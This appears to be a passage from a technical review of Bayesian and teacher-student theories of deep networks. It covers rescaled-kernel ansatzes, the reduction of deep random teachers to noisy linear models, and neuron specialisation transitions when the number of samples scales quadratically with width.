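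A Wishart matrix is a sum of the products $gg^\top$ over independent Gaussian vectors $g$. In a linear network, each layer's kernel matrix is exactly of this type, given the layer below, and this is why a single number could describe its fluctuations. Baglioni and colleagues assume that the fluctuations from each nonlinear layer, once they have passed through the layers above, still act like those of a Wishart matrix around the correct mean. Each layer then contributes one number $q_\ell$, and the kernel becomes $QK$ with $Q=q_1q_2\cdots q_L$. For equal widths the action is

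$$S=\sum_{\ell=1}^L(q_\ell-\log q_\ell)+\frac1p\log\det\Big(I+\frac{QK}{T}\Big)+\frac1p\,y^\top(QK+TI)^{-1}y .$$

Given the ansatz, minimising $S$ gives the exact limit, provided the two terms containing the data converge as the dataset grows. The ansatz is exact for linear networks and approximate for nonlinear ones. The ReLU has a nonzero mean, but Baglioni and colleagues argue that this does not affect the action in the limit. The resulting theory is the one Li and Sompolinsky had tried heuristically by putting the ReLU kernel into their linear formulas. It had worked in their simulations up to about five layers.

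The ansatz has to be accurate for rare fluctuations as well as typical ones. At $p=200$, a single $q_\ell$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 under the prior, so a posterior value of 0.5 is five standard deviations away. The ansatz puts its probability at about $e^{-19.3}$, whereas a Gaussian approximation would give $e^{-12.5}$, which is roughly 900 times larger. Baglioni and colleagues measured these tails for $Q$ with a special sampling method. The tails were clearly not Gaussian and lay close to the predicted curve for networks with error-function activations. The discrepancies were larger for ReLU networks and grew with depth for both activations.

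The trained networks matched the theory better than one might expect from those discrepancies. In the MNIST test, the task was to distinguish zeros from ones. Every hidden layer had 200 neurons with the error function as activation, the temperature was 0.1, and Baglioni and colleagues varied the depth and the number of training images. They report $R^2=0.993$ for the training error and $0.999$ for the test error. Their $R^2$ takes the infinite-width prediction as its baseline:

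$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared relative errors of the ansatz}}{\text{sum of squared relative errors of the infinite-width theory}} .$$

A value of 0.999 therefore means that the ansatz's typical error is about 3% of the infinite-width theory's error. On CIFAR-10, the test value was 0.955, which corresponds to about 21%. For ReLU networks on Gaussian data, the infinite-width theory's and the ansatz's curves of error against depth crossed near three layers, and the sampled networks followed the ansatz. A correction proportional to depth could not produce this crossing.

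The ansatz also extends to networks with several outputs and to deep convolutional networks, though the convolutional version needs an additional approximation. For ten classes of FashionMNIST images, with 500 training samples and 250 neurons per layer, the predicted squared test error was within 5% of the sampled one. In convolutional networks trained to distinguish pullovers from coats, the theory reproduced much of the shift in the mean prediction for individual images, but it overestimated many of these shifts in a ten-class convolutional classifier.

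Another experiment shows that a rescaled kernel can predict the errors of networks whose hidden layers have changed a great deal. Baglioni and colleagues divided the output by a further factor of $\sqrt p$, which makes the hidden weights adapt more, and lowered the temperature to match. In a four-layer ReLU network trained to tell cars from planes, the last layer's kernel matrix developed clear blocks for the two classes. The kernel $QK$ has no such blocks, yet it predicted the test error well. The error was much lower than with the usual scaling, almost entirely because individual networks varied less around the mean.

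### Where deep networks depart from the ansatz

Baglioni and colleagues found two systematic deviations, both at large depth and large $n/p$. The first builds up gradually with depth. On Gaussian inputs with $n/p=2.5$, the predictions for ReLU networks were accurate for one layer but started to drift from the samples beyond three. With the error function as activation, the mismatch in test error was at most 5 to 8%. A likely cause is that each layer adds a small error to the predicted distribution of $Q$, but the ansatz may also neglect differences between directions in the prior. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the theory still worked at the same ratio and similar depths.

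The second deviation is an abrupt drop in error, which appeared on CIFAR-10 in ReLU networks with more than five hidden layers, at $n/p=2.5$ and a temperature of 0.01. The training and test errors first reached a plateau, fluctuating around steady values that agreed with the ansatz. After a long time, up to millions of updates for some algorithms, both fell to lower values that the theory does not predict. Baglioni and colleagues never saw a network return to the plateau. The plateau behaves like a metastable state, which looks like equilibrium for a long time but is not. At these depths the ansatz seems to describe the metastable state instead of the posterior.

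Four sampling algorithms gave the same result, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. The drop became sharper as the width and the number of samples grew together, which suggests that it persists in the proportional limit. Its cause is unknown. The drop also makes agreement with the theory in other deep networks somewhat less conclusive, since a run that stops on the plateau would appear to have converged and to confirm the theory.

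## Fully trained networks with a matching teacher: reduction to a linear model and its end

The theory of rescaled kernels takes the labels as given. If a teacher network of known architecture generates them, one can also ask what the lowest error achievable by any learner is. Suppose that the teacher has $L$ hidden layers, each with a width proportional to $d$, and that all its weights are independent Gaussian variables. The student has the same architecture and knows everything about the teacher except the weights. It predicts by averaging the network's output over the posterior distribution of the weights. Its expected squared error, called the Bayes-optimal error, is the lowest that any method can achieve.

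### A deep teacher reduced to a noisy linear one

Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, conjectured that when $n$ and all the widths grow in proportion to $d$, the Bayes-optimal error is the same as for a much simpler teacher with labels

$$y=c\,(\theta\cdot x)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\;\zeta .$$

Here $\theta$ is a random vector of length about 1, and $\zeta$ is standard Gaussian noise drawn independently for each sample. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025) proved this for smooth odd activations in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*. If the deep teacher applies a further function to its output, the simple teacher does too, which makes it a generalised linear model.

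The numbers $c$ and $\epsilon$ come from applying the linear-plus-noise rule once per layer. Start from $v_0=1$, and for a standard Gaussian $G$ compute

$$v_\ell=\mathbb E\big[\sigma(\sqrt{v_{\ell-1}}\,G)^2\big],\qquad b_\ell=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(\sqrt{v_{\ell-1}}\,G)\big],\qquad e_\ell=v_\ell-b_\ell^2\,v_{\ell-1}.$$

The variance of a neuron's output in layer $\ell$ is $v_\ell$, the slope of its best linear approximation is $b_\ell$, and the variance of the remainder is $e_\ell$. In the first layer, $b_1=\mu_1$ and $e_1=\mu_*^2$. Each later layer multiplies the signal by its slope, does the same to the noise it receives, and adds noise of its own:

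$$c=b_1b_2\cdots b_L,\qquad \epsilon=e_L+b_L^2\,e_{L-1}+\dots+b_L^2\cdots b_2^2\,e_1 .$$

For the error function, the averages are $v_\ell=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{2v_{\ell-1}}{1+2v_{\ell-1}}$ and $b_\ell=2/\sqrt{\pi(1+2v_{\ell-1})}$. Two layers give:

| layer | $v_\ell$ | $b_\ell$ | $e_\ell$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.651 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.812 | 0.013 |

The signal coefficient is $c=0.651\times0.812\approx0.529$, and the added noise has variance $\epsilon=0.013+0.812^2\times0.040\approx0.040$. As a check, $0.529^2+0.040\approx0.320$, which matches the variance of the teacher's output. The noise makes up 12% of that variance, compared with 9% for a single layer.

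With Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, ridge regression with the right penalty gives the best prediction for the simple teacher, so the error follows from the Marchenko-Pastur equation. In this example, if the labels have no other noise, the Bayes-optimal error is 0.127 at $n=d$, 0.071 at $n=2d$ and 0.044 at $n=10d$. It cannot fall below 0.040 in the proportional limit, even though the teacher is deterministic and its architecture is known.

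### Removing one layer at a time

Cui and colleagues derived their formula with the replica method. The calculation requires the outputs of trained networks on a random input to be Gaussian. The theorems about frozen layers establish this for random weights, but trained weights depend on the data. By Bayes' rule, if one draws a teacher from the prior, generates data with it and then draws a student from the posterior, the student's weights have the same overall distribution as the teacher's. A trained network on its own is therefore a typical random network, but it still depends on the teacher. Cui and colleagues conjectured that every student neuron has an overlap of order only $1/\sqrt d$ with every teacher neuron.

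Camilli and colleagues do not need to assume this. They start from the last hidden layer. Let $h$ be the output of the layer below, and take all widths equal to $p$ for simplicity. Removing the last layer means replacing

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\,a\cdot\sigma\Big(\frac{Wh}{\sqrt p}\Big)\qquad\text{by}\qquad b_L\,\frac{u\cdot h}{\sqrt p}+\sqrt{e_L}\;\zeta ,$$

where $u$ is a new Gaussian weight vector. They connect the two teachers by a path that mixes the outputs with weights $\sqrt{1-t}$ and $\sqrt t$. Along it they track the mutual information per sample between the data and the teacher's unknowns, which measures how much the data reveal and from which one can compute the Bayes-optimal error. If its derivative in $t$ vanishes in the limit, one can remove the layer. Repeating the step $L$ times leaves the linear teacher.

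The derivative contains a term for each sample and one for each pair of samples. The terms for single samples are small because averages over $p$ neurons barely fluctuate. The terms for pairs are harder to control because there are about $n^2$ of them. Two independent inputs are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of order $1/\sqrt d$, and the hidden layers preserve this. For each pair, the product of the neurons' outputs therefore agrees with its linear approximation to leading order, with a difference of order $1/d$. These differences are multiplied by random, uncorrelated factors, so their sum is of order $n/d$ rather than $n^2/d$. The small fluctuations of $\log Z$ per sample, where $Z$ is the normalising constant of the posterior, contribute a further factor of order $1/\sqrt d$.

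The resulting bound on the change in mutual information per sample is a constant times

$$\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac nd}+\frac nd\Big)\frac1{\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ stands for the smallest of the input dimension and the widths. The bound still vanishes when $n$ grows faster than $d$, as long as $n/d^{3/2}$ goes to zero. Near that boundary it is weak. For $n=d^{1.4}$ it shrinks like $d^{-0.1}$, so $d$ has to grow a thousandfold to halve it.

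The theorem requires Gaussian inputs with independent entries, Gaussian weights in every layer, and an activation and output function that are odd with bounded first and second derivatives. This excludes the ReLU and labels given by a sign function. The conjecture of Cui and colleagues also covers classification, correlated inputs and any activation with mean zero. They tested it for one hidden layer of shifted ReLU neurons by sampling the posterior at $d=1{,}000$, and the errors agreed well with the formula.

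### The linear model has its own data

In the theorem, one student learns from the deep teacher's labels and another from the linear teacher's labels, and their errors agree in the limit. Camilli and colleagues point out that this shared error is not the error of a linear model trained on the deep teacher's data.

Cui and colleagues give a non-rigorous argument that ridge regression on the deep teacher's data reaches the Bayes-optimal error when the penalty equals the noise-to-signal ratio $\epsilon/c^2$. The nonlinear part of the target affects ridge regression as noise does. For the two erf layers this ratio is 0.14. In simulations with $d=500$, hidden layers of width 700 and the activation $\tanh(2x)$, ridge regression on the original data followed the optimal curve for one and two hidden layers. A network of width 1,500, with all layers trained by gradient descent, did not get below that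 curve.

Kernel regression also reaches the optimum, but when its self-induced penalty is already too large, the explicit penalty has to be negative (about $-0.24$ in one example). With random features of finite width, the error stays above the optimum whatever the penalty. In classification, the predicted error rate exceeded the optimum by about $10^{-4}$ for logistic regression and about $10^{-3}$ for ridge regression on the $\pm1$ labels.

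### Learning features without recovering the teacher's

A fully trained network is no better than linear regression in this limit, although other theories predict feature learning there. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes weak feature learning, in which the hidden weights adapt to the data but have no overlap with the teacher's weights, from strong feature learning, in which the network recovers the teacher's weights. The reduction to a linear model rules out only the strong kind.

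The Bayesian networks with rescaled kernels, whose hidden layers adapt to the labels, are an example of the weak kind. With a matching teacher, the labels are a typical draw from the student's prior, so even the rescaling disappears ($q=1$).

The theorem is consistent with the results on large gradient steps, where a number of samples proportional to $d$ was enough to learn a nonlinear function, because the targets are different. A single-index target has one unknown direction, which amounts to $d$ numbers. A random teacher of width $p$ has $pd$ unknown weights, and each of its neurons contributes only about $1/p$ of the output's variance. The theorem is about the average over such teachers, so it does not rule out learning a nonlinear target with few directions.

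### When the samples match the parameters

Counting unknowns also suggests that the reduction ends when $n$ is of order $d^2$. With $p$ proportional to $d$, the teacher has of order $d^2$ weights, so a student needs about that many samples to determine them. Cui and colleagues tested this with a noiseless ReLU teacher of width 20, a student of width 30 and $d=30$, training the student with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. With $n$ of order $d^2$, the student's squared error was about $10^{-5}$, roughly a thousand times smaller than that of kernel regression, which can learn only the quadratic part of the target.

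The theory came later, when Maillard, Troiani and colleagues gave the first closed formula for the Bayes-optimal error at this scale in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024). Their formula covers neurons that square their input. Barbier and colleagues then used the replica method to derive formulas for networks with one hidden layer and a general activation, and for deeper networks with restricted activations. They have not proved these formulas.

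Their starting point is again a Gaussian assumption: on a fresh input, the outputs of the teacher and of students drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian. Histograms at $d=300$ support it. But the covariance of these outputs is no longer that of a linear model. For one hidden layer, with output weights $a$ of mean 0 and mean square 1, the error without label noise can be written as

$$\mu_2^2\,(1-R)+\sum_{k\ge3}\mu_k^2\;\mathbb E\big[a^2\big(1-Q(a)^k\big)\big],$$

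where $\mu_k^2$ is the power of the activation's degree-$k$ part. The number $R$ measures how well the quadratic parts of student and teacher agree. $Q(a)$ is the overlap between the weight vector of a teacher neuron with output weight $a$ and that of its counterpart in the student. Both are 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. There is no linear term, because $d^2$ samples determine the linear part exactly.

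The quadratic part is a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix, which the student can partly learn from $d^2$ samples without recovering any individual neuron. The cubic part has about $d^3/6$ coefficients, too many to estimate separately from that many samples. The student can learn it only by recovering the hidden weights, which also determine all the higher parts.

### Before and after specialisation

With few samples per parameter, $Q(a)$ is zero for all neurons. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's hidden weights, as long as they have mean 0 and variance 1. This universality concerns the teacher, not the features. For example, a teacher with weights $\pm1$ is as hard to learn as one with Gaussian weights. The student learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher, and the rest acts as noise. An odd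 activation has no quadratic part, so the error stays at $\mu_*^2$ however much $n/d^2$ grows within this phase. For one layer of erf neurons that is 0.040, which is also the limit of the error in the proportional theory at large $n/d$.

Specialisation is the transition at which $Q(a)$ becomes positive and individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons. For the erf layer, an overlap of 0.9 in every neuron would reduce the error from 0.040 to 0.012. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, put the transition at $n\approx5.54\,d^2$, or about 11 samples per hidden weight, for ReLU neurons with equal output weights, $p=d/2$ and noise of variance 0.1. After the transition, the error depends on the distribution of the teacher's weights.

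Purely quadratic neurons are an exception, as *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) also notes. With equal output weights, the function $\sum_j(w_j\cdot x)^2$ depends only on $W^\top W$. Replacing $W$ with $OW$, for any rotation $O$, leaves the function unchanged, so with Gaussian weights the individual neurons cannot be identified from any amount of data.

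This exception also tests the theory. A rigorous solution for quadratic neurons with Gaussian weights shows no specialisation, but the equations of Barbier and colleagues seem to predict it for widths below about $d$. The quantity that determines the phase differs by at most about 1% between the two phases, so the discrepancy may be due to numerical error, but Barbier and colleagues cannot say whether the theory is exact when the activation has a quadratic part. They conjecture that it is exact for one hidden layer without that part, and have a partial proof.

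The theory also predicted the errors on non-Gaussian inputs. Barbier and colleagues reduced MNIST images to 12 by 12 pixels and labelled them with a random teacher network. Except at small $n$, the measured errors agreed with the prediction for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. As with the random teachers in earlier sections, these labels do not indicate which digit an image shows.

### Strong neurons and early layers come first

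A neuron with a large output weight affects the labels more, so the student can recover it from fewer samples. Barbier and colleagues simulated a $\tanh(2x)$ teacher with output weights of $\pm1.34$ and $\pm0.45$. The neurons with larger weights specialised first, and the others followed at about $n=5d^2$ with a much smaller drop in error. Gaussian output weights give a continuous series of such transitions.

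Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, derive a simple criterion for activations without a quadratic part. Scale the output weights so that their squares sum to 1. Neuron $j$ is then recoverable when

$$\frac nd\;\frac{a_j^2}{\tau^2+\text{error}}$$

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the label noise. If all neurons are equal, $a_j^2=1/p$ and the required $n$ is proportional to $pd$, the number of hidden weights. A neuron that carries a fixed share of the output passes the threshold once $n$ is a large enough multiple of $d$. The criterion thus connects random wide teachers with targets that depend on a few directions. Each recovered neuron also lowers the error in the denominator, which helps with the next one.

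If the teacher's output weights fall off like $1/j$, the number of recoverable neurons grows like $\sqrt{n/d}$, and the error falls like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Once all neurons are recoverable, the error falls like $pd/n$. For such a teacher with $d=200$, $p=100$ and $n=2pd$, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error after training with Adam than one as wide as the teacher, because the wider student's extra neurons had fitted directions that the data could not determine. Nguyen and Barbier's derivation is heuristic. It treats one teacher neuron at a time, which gives a generalised linear model for each neuron, coupled to the others through the overall error. It also assumes that each student neuron overlaps with at most one teacher neuron.

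With two hidden layers, the one nearer the input specialises first. In the equations of Barbier and colleagues, the later layer's overlap can be positive only if the earlier layer's is. The student can also partly learn the product of the two weight matrices without knowing either factor. The sharpness of the transitions depends on the output weights. With Gaussian output weights and widths of $d/2$, the second layer specialised after the first, in a smooth transition at about $n=2.8d^2$, whereas with equal output weights it jumped, together with the product matrix. In Nguyen and Barbier's later analysis of unequal output weights, the first layer and the strongest neurons of the second specialise in a single jump at $n$ of order $pd$.

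For three or more layers, the theory covers only activations without a linear or quadratic part. All layers then specialise at the same sample size, though later layers have smaller overlaps. Deeper teachers need more samples per layer.

### What training reaches

In one experiment, Barbier and colleagues compared the optimal network with a random features model at $d=150$, using teachers of width 75. The random features model had width $3\times75\times150=33{,}750$, about three times the number of parameters in the network. Even with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, its error was clearly higher than the optimal network's for both ReLU and $\tanh(2x)$ neurons. The network's sampled errors agreed with the theory.

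This comparison shows the performance that the data allow, which training may not reach. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that uses gradients to make large moves, and started it close to the teacher's weights, which no real learner can do. Without specialisation, the network's advantage over kernel methods may be small. Barbier and colleagues write that the network outperforms kernel regression in the universal phase too, but in this experiment a fast algorithm that follows the universal error only matched a well-tuned kernel.

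From a random start, the same sampler quickly reached the error of the universal phase and stayed there, even where the specialised solution was optimal. In the simulations, the time to escape grew exponentially with $d$. This plateau is a metastable state like the one Baglioni and colleagues found in deep ReLU networks, although those networks were trained on real images and the cause may differ.

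Adam was also stuck for a time that grew exponentially with $d$. Its error plateaued close to the universal error for $\tanh(2x)$ neurons and at twice the universal error for ReLU neurons. The factor of two arises because the teacher and a network drawn from the posterior are statistically interchangeable, so each differs from the posterior average by the same mean squared amount, and from the other by twice that amount. Averaging $s$ such networks reduces the factor to $(s+1)/s$. With a teacher of width 100, an Adam-trained student of width 500 had about the error expected from averaging five networks. Extra width brought the student closer to the universal error but did not produce specialisation.

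In networks with two hidden layers, Adam stopped at the universal error. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo got somewhat further, stopping in a state where the first layer had specialised but the second had not.

All these examples of slow training have output weights that take only a few values. With Gaussian output weights, Barbier and colleagues found no clear evidence either way and call for larger simulations. In that case, a few neurons with large output weights may help training get started. Cui and colleagues' early success also used Gaussian output weights, with $d=30$, where even an exponentially growing time can be short. It therefore does not show that ordinary training reaches the optimum when $d$ is large.

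### Are language models in this regime?

Barbier and colleagues argue that the $d^2$ regime is the relevant one for large language models. Compute-optimal training increases the number of parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, and typical sizes are between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. At fixed depth, the number of parameters grows like $d^2$ with layer width $d$, so the number of tokens does too.

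This is a convincing argument against the proportional limit. A model with $10^{11}$ parameters and layers $10^4$ neurons wide, trained on $10^{11}$ tokens, has one token per parameter but ten million tokens per unit of width. A proportional number of samples would be of order $10^4$, and even the extended range of Camilli and colleagues' theorem ends around $d^{3/2}=10^6$. The reduction to a linear model does not apply at such a ratio. A model trained on more tokens than the compute-optimal rule prescribes is even further from the proportional limit.

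It is a weaker argument that the $d^2$ theory describes language models. The theory assumes independent samples, whereas neighbouring tokens in a text depend strongly on each other. Its teacher is a random network with the student's own architecture, but the training text did not come from such a network. Part of a language model's parameter count also comes from its many layers, while the theory holds the depth fixed and, beyond two hidden layers, excludes all the usual activations. Most importantly, the ratio of tokens to parameters determines what an optimal learner could extract, and a practical training algorithm may extract less. In the simulations with equal output weights, Adam had enough data to specialise but failed to do so in any reasonable time. Barbier and colleagues acknowledge that language models are far more intricate than the networks they study, and hope only that some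 of the insights carry over qualitatively.
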